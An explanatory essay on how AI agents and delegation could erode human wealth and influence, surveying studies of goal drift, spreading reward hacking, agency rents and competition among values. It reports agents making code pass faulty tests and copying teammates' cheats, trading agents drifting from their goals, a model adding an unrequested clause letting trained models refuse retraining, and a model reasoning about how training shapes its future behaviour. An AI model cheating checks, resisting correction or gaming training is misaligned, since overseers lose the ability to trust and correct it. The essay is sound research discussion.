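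The scores overstate drift a little. Arike and colleagues counted a run as zero if the agent invested more faithfully under pressure than without it, so an erratic agent that drifted in no particular direction would still score above zero. What the agents did wrong is also somewhat unclear. A human manager who heard the fund's stakeholders complain every quarter might reasonably ask whether the goal had changed, so the agents' mistake may have been acting without asking.

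Emphatically telling the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the other significantly reduced drift in all four models. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study that drew on the same code, also concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

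In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while in order to cut emissions later. Arike and colleagues used this version to look for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. All four models returned to the original goal less fully after longer periods of profit-seeking. But drift also correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the record of the job grew longer. An agent that has bought oil shares for eight quarters may buy more in the ninth because the record is full of such purchases, without coming to value profit. The model itself doesn't change during the job, so a new agent with the same instructions starts without that history.

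### Spreading from one agent to another

Agents that work in teams often read each other's work, so one agent can copy another's lapse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

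Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

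Other models reacted less strongly or not at all. When the record contained one accepted cheat, cheating rose from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns against reading much into this ranking, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because acceptance signals permission or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which fits the permission explanation. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats and left them in the record, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated, so rejecting bad work in public can teach others how to do it. Warnings from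 honest agents helped, but mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent was designed to cheat in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When they posted warnings, it was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

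The habit of cheating lasted within a single conversation but weakened when a new agent took over. Within a conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent had only its predecessor's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Agents that wanted to cheat for its own sake would presumably have kept cheating. The experiments show that a group of agents can quickly adopt a bad practice, but the evidence covers only programming tasks with a faulty test, and it doesn't show agents acquiring a rival set of values.

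Replacing agents is a simple correction in such cases, but it works only if firms also remove the bad example. They usually keep shared code, notes and records of accepted work because these make the next job easier. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that was accepted and then stored in shared memory or used to train a model would have a lasting effect.

### Passing to successors

Christiano worried that human owners never find heirs with exactly their values. Software can avoid part of that problem because a model can be copied exactly. But firms also replace their models with better ones, which are newly trained rather than copied. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each successor kept 98% of its predecessor's aims. Half of the original aims would be gone after about 34 generations. That would take about 850 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than nine years for a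 developer that trains four generations of models a year.

Losses need not add up in this way, because developers can train each model towards their original written aims instead of its predecessor's behaviour. The risk grows as AI systems write the training material and grade the results. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft ethical dilemmas, answer them and revise the answers. They chose it because the more powerful Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They also tried using an AI grader to pick out good examples, but got worse results than with another AI judge. They believe the grader, like Claude, had a poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in these situations. An AI grader can't correct a fault it shares with the model, and in this case people had to notice it.

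AI systems can also repair faults in other models. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human help to reduce ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It improved the scores on public tests for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring success in alignment research is very hard, and the results from *Teaching Claude Why* show that a score can improve while broader behaviour does not.

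A small incident shows how an unrequested change could go unnoticed. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Lundqvist (2026) recounts asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would teach another model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude's draft added an exception that let a model refuse to personally carry out a change it found abhorrent. In his tests, the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. When he pressed Claude about the exception, it said it found no reason for it in its notes and had probably copied a common phrase. Lundqvist calls his evidence highly anecdotal and suspects that Claude does worse at tasks it dislikes. Whichever explanation is right, he found the exception only because the experiment failed and he asked why.

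*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes how a Chinese language model reasoned during standard tests by Apollo Research. Without any prompting, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. Their best guess is that it grew out of habits of working out what a test rewards. OpenAI has also seen such habits in its own models late in training.

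GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. That is reassuring about those cases, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and pursue those goals later. Correction would then fail unnoticed, because training would reward the good behaviour without changing the goals. Højmark and Newman did not observe this in GLM-5.3. They found the reasoning in occasional transcripts and did not report a lasting aim behind it.

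### Which agents become common

The average behaviour of agents can change even if no single agent does. If agents differ, their copies resemble them, and some kinds are copied more than others, those kinds become more common. Biologists call this natural selection when the copies are offspring. People or other AI systems copy AI agents, usually the ones that seem to work best.

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the effect of selection from changes within agents:

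change in the average = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is the trait of interest, such as the fraction of a principal's money that an agent diverts. Each agent leaves w copies, and W is the average of w. Δz is the difference in z between an agent and its copies, Cov is the covariance, and E is the average over all agents. The first term is positive if agents that divert more also leave more copies. The second term covers everything that changes a goal between an agent and its copies.

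Suppose 100 agents manage money, and 10 of them divert 20% of it while the other 90 divert nothing, so the average is 2%. The diverting agents bring in more for the firms that run them, so each is replaced by 1.5 copies on average, while each honest agent is replaced by one. The next round has 90 honest agents and 15 that divert, and the average rises to 2.86%, although no agent's goal has changed. If every copy also diverts one percentage point more than its original, the average is 3.86%. Preventing drift within individual agents would remove that extra point, but the average would still rise as the diverting agents multiplied. They would be the majority after six rounds.

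Selection can equally favour agents that serve the people who delegate to them. If clients dismiss agents that divert money, those agents are copied less and become rare. The outcome depends on what the people choosing the agents want and what they can see. When nobody can judge the work, the agents that spread are those that earn the most, are hardest to switch off, or look best on whatever measure remains. Their makers may not have intended this, since one careless maker or one accident in training is enough to produce the kind of agent that spreads.

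Vaid's programming problems show how selecting agents with a poor test can favor cheats. Almost the only way to pass the faulty test was to cheat, so a firm that ran 1,000 separate agents and kept only those whose code passed would have kept roughly 70, nearly all of them cheats. Vaid didn't run such an experiment, and all the agents were sessions of the same model, so copying the survivors would not have passed on any lasting difference. But the firm would pass on the cheating if it saved the survivors' transcripts as examples or trained the next model on them.

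The case for selection among AI agents currently rests more on this kind of reasoning than on measurement. None of these experiments had agents that earned money and multiplied according to their earnings. Selection also needs variety among agents, which may be limited if most principals hire copies of the same three or four models. This would slow the spread of agents that divert wealth from their principals, but a goal that one developer taught imperfectly would then affect millions of principals at once.

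## How owners lose wealth to the agents that manage it

An AI manager can cost its owner wealth even if its goals never change. Human stewards, lawyers and fund managers with ordinary aims have long kept something for themselves when their clients couldn't check their work. Economists call this an agency rent, meaning what a delegate keeps because its principal can't fully watch or judge its work. If a gardener works eight hours and bills for ten because nobody was home, the pay for the other two hours is a rent.

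In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes such rents from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what she wanted. For example, a gardener who misunderstands his instructions and cuts down the wrong tree causes a loss but gains nothing. Rents and agency failure are both bad for the principal, but only rents give the agent wealth to invest.

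### Why competition doesn't remove the rent

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020), a review of what economists' models of delegation imply for AI, originally claimed that agents "will" get some rents. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, objected that if many gardeners want a job, one of them should offer to do it honestly for less, until no rent is left. Carlier and Davidson conceded that they had overstated their case and changed the claim to say that AI agents "could" get some rents.

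*Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) uses a model to show how a rent can survive even when managers are plentiful and the investor dictates the terms. Suppose a project yields 100 if the manager does the work. If he shirks, it fails half the time, and he gains 10 in leisure or side income. He has no savings, so the investor can't fine him, and the worst she can do is dismiss him unpaid.

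If the investor promises her manager a wage w for success, he earns w by working and w/2 + 10 on average by shirking, so he will work only if w is at least 20. A rival who offers to do the job for 15 would earn 17.5 on average by shirking, so he would shirk. The investor should turn him down, because she expects to keep 42.5 if she hires him and 80 if she pays the first manager 20.

In general, let R be the project's yield, p the chance that shirking ruins it, and b the manager's gain from shirking as a fraction of the loss he causes on average. He works if

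w ≥ (1 − p) × w + b × p × R, which simplifies to w ≥ b × R.

In the example, b is 10/50, or 0.2, so the rent is 20% of the yield. Biais and Landier assume that b rises with the complexity of the task, because a manager with more parts to check is more tempted to skip some. They found that pay in American firms between 2010 and 2016 grew significantly more in industries where complexity had increased more, though they don't claim that complexity was the cause. They also expect rents to rise when people would earn little by investing for themselves, which could happen if only AI systems understood the markets.

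An investor can keep a manager honest for much less money if she can dismiss him. In the two-period version of the model, she fires a manager whose project fails and holds back part of his pay until the end. The same reasoning applies to a job that yields 100 a year for thirty years, if neither side discounts the future. The investor promises the manager 20 at the end if no year has failed. That one payment keeps him honest every year and costs her 0.7% of the total yield of 3,000. If she can neither dismiss him nor withhold later payments, she must offer him 20 every year, or 20% of the total.

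People who lose control of their AI systems lose the ability to replace them, even if the systems are no greedier than before. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how that might happen. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other workforce to turn to, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

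An AI that wants only what its principal wants gains nothing from shirking, so b is zero and there is no rent. Imperfect training and the other causes of goal drift would push b above zero.

### What a steady rent does to the owner's share

Suppose that a delegate keeps a fraction f of the owner's assets each year and reinvests it at the same return r that the owner earns. The owner's wealth then grows at the rate r − f, while the two holdings together grow at r. After t years,

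owner's share = exp((r − f) × t) / exp(r × t) = exp(−f × t).

The return cancels out, so the share falls at the same speed whether the economy is booming or stagnant. It halves after 0.693/f years, or about 69 years when f is 1% and 14 years when f is 5%.

| Delegate keeps each year | Owner's share halves after | Owner's share after 30 years | Owner's wealth after 30 years, if assets return 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
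| 0.1% | 693 years | 97% | 4.3 times the start |
| 1% | 69 years | 74% | 3.3 times the start |
| 5% | 14 years | 22% | unchanged |
| 10% | 7 years | 5% | 0.2 times the start |

At 1%, an owner who looks only at her bank statement sees her money more than triple in thirty years, so she has little reason to complain. By the time her share has halved, she is sixteen times as rich as when she started.

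A delegate's rents usually depend on what the assets earn, as in Biais and Landier's model, so growth matters. If a delegate keeps 20% of returns, it takes 1% of assets a year when capital earns 5%, but 20% a year when capital earns 100%. The owner's share halves in 69 years at 5% and in three and a half years at 100%.

Rents also add up when agents delegate to other agents. Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) point out that institutional investors now hold much of corporate America, and their managers have agency problems with the people whose money they invest. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the same problem arises when one AI agent hands work to another, because each knows things the other doesn't. If a fund, its AI manager and that manager's sub-agents each keep 1% of the assets a year, the saver's share halves in about 23 years.

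Ordinary investment fees haven't had this effect on savers as a class, partly because human fund managers spend much of their income on houses and school fees. An AI with no household could reinvest everything, but only if it can keep what it takes. It can't save if people switch it off after each task, and if it belongs to a company, its gains may go to the shareholders. In that case wealth moves from one group of people to another, and the world's resources drift towards the shareholders' values.

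### Would smarter agents take more?

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is the best-known account of losing influence through delegation. In its scenario, machine learning gets much better at goals that are easy to measure, such as raising an investor's wealth on paper, than at goals that aren't, such as raising her effective control over resources. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. People do get richer for a while, and informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong.

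In the second part of the story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They make themselves useful to gain it, and rewarding them for seeming nice only encourages them to seem nice. The story may end with many automated systems failing at once, or with leaders finding one day that their institutions ignore their orders.

Hanson replied that this doesn't fit what economists know about delegation. He finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in step with the value of the work, so if AI lets people do twice as much, agents gain twice as much in rents and people lose twice as much through agency failures. Economists haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and predict modest rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers would be better off with smarter candidates.

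Even if Hanson is right about the size of rents, the owner's share can still fall. If rents stay a constant fraction of the value of the work, the owner's share in the formula tends towards zero. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano about this, and he said that his scenario doesn't require unusually high rents. Rents make AI systems collectively richer relative to people. People may be better off in absolute terms unless conflict follows, but they also care about their share of influence over the future.

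Hanson answered that worries about relative wealth are very old, and that an essay about manipulation and bad measurements is plainly about agency failure. He has a point about the text, since advisers who fool their clients are a standard agency problem. But the first part of Christiano's essay ends with people's values as one force among many in a civilization that has spread through the stars, which is a claim about people's relative share of influence.

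They also disagree about whether agency problems get worse when the agent is smarter than the principal. Christiano objected that the standard models make the principal as clever as the agent. If she is less clever, he expects the same losses as when the agent has private information. In the young king's case, he said, the trouble begins when a neighboring king gets smarter advisers. The rivalry then becomes too complex for the boy to follow, so he must defer more and more to his own advisers. Hanson replied that only particular kinds of private information, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort, cause agency problems. He said that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent without producing huge extra rents, and asked Christiano for a concrete model that does produce them.

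Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers. They concluded that existing work is consistent with AI agents earning some rents but gives little evidence about how large the rents would be. Results in this field depend heavily on each model's assumptions. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which excludes the case in which an AI does something harmful that nobody had thought of. Hanson answered that ordinary employers overlook things too, so if this mattered much, economists would have had good reason to model it.

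Some of the conditions that Hanson says make delegation harder seem likely to apply to AI, but others may not. Agents cause more trouble when principals and rival agents can't see what they know and do, and when they can coordinate easily. Both conditions seem likely for copies of one model that reason in ways people can't read. Impatient and risk-averse agents also cause more trouble, but an AI need not be either. Carlier and Davidson add that AI is easy to copy, so a principal could hold an auction among nearly identical agents and hire the one that needs the smallest rent. An auction wouldn't protect the principal from a fault that all the copies share.

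Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Rents would stay as modest as Hanson expects only if institutions can detect and punish abuse, and Armstrong doubts that people can count on such institutions against powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would soon notice if they couldn't hold AI systems to their contracts, and would stop using them. That reply holds early on, while people still have an alternative, but not in the situation Christiano described, where they have none.

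Few experiments bear on this. In a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives, but those models are now old and the task was simple. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economics of delegation and the law of agency to newer systems that plan and carry out complex tasks. No one has measured how large a fraction AI agents would keep.

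### Owning the capital may not be enough

People lose rents to delegates that work for them, and they could also lose wealth to AI systems that work for nobody. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that this would happen even in a peaceful, gradual transition that began with people owning everything.

His first reason is that capital changes form. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories and railways then earned far more and could grow much faster, so industrialists who began with little overtook the landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps including ownership of digital minds. Owners of today's assets would have to recognise the new kinds early and pay the cost of switching.

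Millidge argues that owners can't avoid this problem by buying a little of everything, because nobody can really do so: most growth in a period of upheaval comes from firms that aren't yet on the market. Suppose an index fund holds every existing company, worth 100 in total. Ten years later those companies are worth 150, and new ones outside the fund are worth 50. The fund's investors are 50% richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to 75%. They can buy the new companies once they are listed, but only at the full price, so they don't recover the growth they missed. After a second decade like the first, their share is 56%. Fast-growing firms also often need little outside money, which leaves founders with most of the gains.

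Millidge next argues that owners lose value whenever they misjudge what their capital is worth to someone else. Suppose people form a cartel that owns all the capital and lends it to three AI-run firms. One unit is worth 10 to the first firm, 20 to the second and 30 to the third. If the cartel knew this, it would charge each firm the full amount and collect 60. Since it doesn't, it has to set one price for all three. The best price is 20, which brings in 40 and leaves the third firm with a surplus of 10 to invest for itself. Without a cartel, lenders would undercut each other and the firms would keep more. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close to perfect pricing because harvests were predictable and tenants were much alike. An industrialist, by contrast, knew far better than the landlord what a factory would earn on a given site.

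Small losses to newcomers compound. If existing owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half of the value. If they lost half of their share in each round, they would have an eighth of it left after three rounds. Faster growth would speed up these losses by bringing the rounds closer together.

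His claim that owners must capture 100% of the value or see their share dwindle holds only if no wealth flows back to them. If AI systems gain 1% of people's assets each year, and people gain 0.25% of the AI systems' assets through wages, sales or taxes, people's share falls towards 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%, and stays there. At equal rates it would settle at half. The return flow could be close to zero if, as Patel argued, machines that trade with each other have no need to hire people.

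Millidge's last argument is that people could lose practical power long before they lost ownership, while the old legal forms stayed in place. Managers already know their company better and care about it more than an investor who owns a sliver of hundreds of companies, and shareholders can usually stop only the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with each other, in industries that few people understand. Christiano's investors would likewise have wealth on paper without controlling it.

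*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital an increasingly good substitute for labour, so that money buys more results and people without money lose their power. This can be true even if owners lose wealth to the agents that manage it. A person with shares could become far more powerful than a person without any, while people as a whole own a shrinking part of the economy.

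Apart from the loss of control to managers, everything in Millidge's argument depends on AI systems that own property and act for themselves. When new firms diluted old fortunes, the founders were human, so humanity's share didn't change. Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build independent agents when obedient ones are more useful. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or a slow increase in autonomy, and he wants regulation to prevent them. Some readers thought he was too optimistic, since an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who can't.

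### Did the aristocracy really lose?

Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Millidge says that within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players. He takes this as a warning to people who expect to live off the work of machines.

Several readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that the objectors were looking only at the surviving families. Revolutions, conquest and land reform ruined many noble families, and eighteenth-century Europe had several million nobles, far more than the titled families people remember today.

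*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses the official records of what hereditary peers left when they died. The peers' wealth began to fall only after the First World War, and Bond and Morton found no link to the price of farmland. In *The British aristocracy*, an article for The Conversation, they put peers' average wealth, in today's money, at over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century and about £5 million later.

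These findings undermine a simple version of the analogy, in which factories made landowners poor. They are weaker evidence against the claim that landowners' share of the economy shrank. A national economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about seven times as large in a century, so a family that only doubles its fortune in that time loses more than two thirds of its share. Millidge's argument allows for owners who grow richer while their share falls.

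The rich in general also lost share during the twentieth century, which is stronger evidence against the idea that aristocrats declined because they held on to an outdated kind of capital. If that had been the cause, owners of newer kinds should have done better. A common cause such as war or taxation fits the timing more closely. The top rate of British estate tax was around 80% in the 1950s, though Bond and Morton think it lowered recorded fortunes more by encouraging avoidance than by stopping families from passing wealth on.

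Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, argue that industrialists replaced landowners as the dominant group because of differences in upbringing. In their theory, middle-class parents taught their children patience and hard work because their trades rewarded both, while families living on rents cultivated a taste for leisure. If so, the aristocracy's share of wealth could have fallen because it saved less, even if its stewards were honest and no wealth leaked away. Humans who lived on income from their machines could lose ground in the same way.

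None of these accounts depends on nobles losing their land to the people who managed it, so the history is better evidence of competition from newcomers than of agency rents.

### Owners whose AI is fully aligned

One reader of Millidge's essay accepted most of his analysis but thought that aligned AI would overturn it. The reader imagined that aristocrats had held some percentage of all capital at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and that the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to enriching them. The aristocrats would have had the new inventions, the factory managers and the inside knowledge on their side, and could have kept their share.

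This objection succeeds against most of Millidge's points. An aligned AI could spot new kinds of capital for its owner, find start-ups that no index covers, and estimate what a borrower would pay. It would take no rent, and it would manage companies in the owner's interest even if she never read a report. Owners would still lose some value in trade, but much of it would go to other people's aligned AI systems. An independent AI with 1% of the capital would have no special advantage, as in Christiano's strategy-stealing argument.

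But the reader's condition is demanding, because the aligned systems must be as capable as the unaligned ones and nearly all owners must have them. An owner whose AI is slightly misaligned still loses her share of wealth slowly, as long as growth stays slow. If her manager keeps 2% of returns, her share takes 693 years to halve when capital earns 5% a year, but 35 years when it earns 100%.

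## Why some values lose out even when AI is aligned

Even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants and keeps nothing for itself, people with some values could still lose their share of the world's resources, because living by those values means giving up profits that others will take. An AI that serves an honest shopkeeper will refuse to cheat customers. A rival's AI, just as loyal, will cheat them if the rival wants it to, and the rival may earn enough from this to buy the honest shopkeeper's business.

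In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to distinguish this problem from others that people confuse with it. He defines "goodness" loosely, with examples that include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He fears that intense competition would erode these because they are inefficient, much as a demanding job allows just enough holiday to keep people working.

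### Labour, values and the things people value

Suppose a mother hires a guard to protect her children. The guard supplies the labour, the mother's love for her children directs it, and the children are what she values. Often one person fills all these roles, as when a farmer works to feed himself. Carlsmith expects AI to separate them. He argues that human labour will be "wildly uncompetitive" at almost everything in the long run.

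Human values could still direct work that people no longer do. Carlsmith imagines that everyone has an AI that earns money, fights off threats and gives its owner the proceeds to spend. He finds this picture strange and doubts that goals separate so cleanly from the skill of pursuing them. The picture is still useful because it sets aside the weakness of human labour and leaves only the question of whether human values can compete.

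Researchers call the extra cost of making AI serve one's values an alignment tax. Carlsmith points out that this tax has two sources. The first is the difficulty of training AI to pursue the intended values. It may be easier to train a system to collect clicks than to do good, because clicks are easier to count. The second is the values themselves, which can rule out profitable choices. Suppose two investors both have aligned AI. The first allows any profitable investment and earns 5% a year, while the second rules out companies that mistreat animals and earns 4%. Better alignment research can't close that gap, because the second investor's AI is already doing what she asked. Over centuries, most of their combined wealth will end up with the first investor, even if he starts with only 1% of it.

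Many readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work feel that something frightening would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Carlsmith thinks the cleanest explanation is that some values put whoever holds them at a disadvantage.

### Competition that everyone would rather stop

Competition can also waste resources without favouring anyone's values. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of income and spend 10 on weapons, leaving 90. Neither can conquer the other. Then each becomes afraid of the other and raises its spending to 40. Neither can conquer the other still, but each has only 60 left. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, meaning competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Another of his examples is a race to settle space, in which every party uses up resources to go faster although all would prefer a slower race.

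The remedy is coordination, such as a treaty that returns both countries to 10 units and lets each check on the other. Carlsmith admits that this is hard to achieve, but he is optimistic, partly because nobody wants the waste and partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify. Christiano likewise expects groups with different aims to approach efficient bargains over time, though he doesn't think this is obvious. Wei Dai replied that coordination could stay hard even in the long run, especially across cosmic distances.

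An arms race between equals makes both sides poorer, but it does not by itself cause value drift. Each country in the example has half of what remains, whether that is 180 units or 120. Their shares change only if one side loses less than the other. Carlsmith argues that *Meditations on Moloch*, a well-known essay on destructive competition, doesn't distinguish these two situations clearly enough. The distinction matters because a treaty that ends the waste may do nothing for the side that is losing.

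### Locusts

The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy a rival's strategy and gain as much from it. It is most convincing when rivals differ only in how they ultimately use what they gain. Carlsmith compares a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both first need energy, factories and security, so the utilitarian can do everything the AI does until they start using their resources for their final goals.

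His counterexample is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that locusts and utilitarians reach neighbouring galaxies at the same time. The locusts burn their galaxy to reach the next 1% faster. The utilitarians could do the same, but they would destroy the galaxy they came to use. Even the paperclip maker would have a reason to hold back, because it couldn't make paperclips from a burnt galaxy.

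A treaty against burning galaxies wouldn't help much. The paperclip maker would gladly stop if everyone else did, but burning galaxies is what locusts want. Similarly, a country that loved weapons for their own sake would regard 40 units of military spending as a benefit. Carlsmith compares making concessions to such a rival to cooperating with a leopard.

He concedes that the example is slightly unfair, because he chose a rival that coordination can't reach. The strategy-stealing assumption would be startling if it meant that no possible value system had any advantage over one's own. But people will face only the rivals that actually appear, and these may not include locusts. Competitors also can't be put in a single ranking from weak to strong, because which one wins can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

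An audience member at Carlsmith's talk objected that there are no locusts now, and that the first ones will be only half locusts. Carlsmith agreed but expects competition to push in that direction. People who come to value growth or power for its own sake may gain an edge over those who treat it as a means, and so become more common. A family firm whose owners want growth for the income may stop at a comfortable size, while one whose owners love growth itself won't. He notes that the philosopher Nick Land believes capitalism already works this way.

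Ordinary differences in values can also put some owners at a disadvantage. Some won't lie or steal, or use methods that involve exploitation or suffering, even if those methods turn out to be the most effective. Others lose time asking whether a plan is wrong, or spend money to keep their successors faithful to their values while rivals don't care what their successors believe. Dai suggested that an AI might even deliberately choose a strategy full of suffering so that decent people couldn't copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

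One reader of Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* observed that people use "values" to mean both goals unrelated to survival, such as making paperclips, and the strategies by which an animal or a traditional culture survives. This explains some of the disagreement about whether good values can compete. Someone who wants paperclips can adopt any strategy, because the goal only affects how they eventually use their resources, but a community that values a slow way of life can't adopt a fast one without giving up what it values.

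Carlsmith thinks people may underrate a world in which locusts won. Its inhabitants would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and they would be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself. He is less hopeful about beauty, since missiles aren't very beautiful, or about kindness, since cooperation is most advantageous among the strong. A questioner suggested that competition might favour goodness because markets reward whatever people want. Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy the wishes of people with money, whatever those wishes are. He thinks a world of unconstrained competition could plausibly be really bad, and that this is reason enough not to just let it happen.

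### Threats, risks and the need to stay alive

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted nearly all of them into three groups. The first group arises because some goals make it easier to gather flexible influence than others do. The second arises because Taylor's theorem about coalitions requires a prize of fixed size, while real rivals can destroy part of the prize. The third arises because people want things besides long-run influence, such as staying alive.

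Christiano had unaligned AI in mind, but several of the failures he describes could also happen with aligned AI, because a person with odd or ruthless aims could use a loyal AI to exploit the same weaknesses.

**Simple goals** are in Finnveden's first group. Two parties that can write down exactly what they want can agree on a mixture of their goals, pool their resources and pursue it together. People who haven't yet decided what they want can't make that kind of agreement, so they need some way to govern what they earn together. Taylor's proof needs each group of people to be as well organised as the rival, so groups that can't cooperate that closely can't match the rival's results.

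Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because he thinks there are acceptable ways for people to cooperate while keeping their options open. They could share the earnings fairly, let members vote down certain uses of them, or hold a lottery. If ten families that each hold 1% of the world's resources agree to a lottery, the winner controls 10%, and the families can bargain in advance over what the winner may do. A lottery would suit people who want to influence the distant future, but not a family that mainly wants a secure home, for whom a one-in-ten chance of ten times the wealth is a terrible deal. Christiano also says many of these arrangements work much better among people who trust each other or want similar things.

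**Threats** belong to the second group. Suppose 99% of the world serves value X and 1% serves value Y, and the Y side threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the Y side carried out the threat, the X side would lose 99 units and the Y side only 1. If the X side refuses and thinks there is a 50% chance the threat is real, it can expect to keep 49.5 units, slightly less than the 50 it would keep by giving in. The X side can't reply with the same threat, because the Y side has almost nothing to lose.

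Y's share would jump from 1% to 50% without any growth, which makes this potentially the fastest kind of value drift. Christiano has no strong view of how serious it is, but he could imagine it being a big deal. If the X side has a firm reputation for never giving in to threats, the Y side gains nothing by making one and loses its last unit by carrying it out. But that reputation won't deter anyone who would be content to see the world destroyed.

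**Recklessness** may also give some values an advantage. People who don't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious people avoid. Christiano thinks this probably isn't a big deal, because it seems much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he doubts that the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong even today. Dai points out that some people might build AI to kill everyone, for example to end all suffering, and Christiano agrees that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

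Christiano's reassurance is more about extinction than about shares of wealth. Suppose that reckless investors start with 1% of all wealth, grow it one percentage point faster each year than everyone else, and cause a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe. They would hold half of all wealth after about 460 years. The world has a 63% chance of lasting that long, so they would probably reach that share without causing a catastrophe.

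Finnveden noticed a milder version of the problem, in which small groups leave larger ones to pay for safety. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 unit and makes a catastrophe 5 percentage points less likely. For a group with 99 of the world's 100 units, the programme is worth about 5 units, so the group pays for it. For a group with the remaining unit, it is worth only 0.05, so that group lets others pay. After one such payment, the small group's share of wealth rises from 1% to only 1.01%, which suggests that free riding alone would shift wealth slowly unless safety were very expensive.

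**Human fragility** belongs to both the first and last groups. People want to stay alive, and they also need to, because an AI that does whatever its owner wants needs the owner around to decide. A rival that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. People may also have an advantage over such a rival, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. Christiano suggests that, as a last resort, people could go into cold storage and have their AI revive them later. He thinks this could work but that most people would hate a world that made it necessary, and he is almost certain that it won't be necessary.

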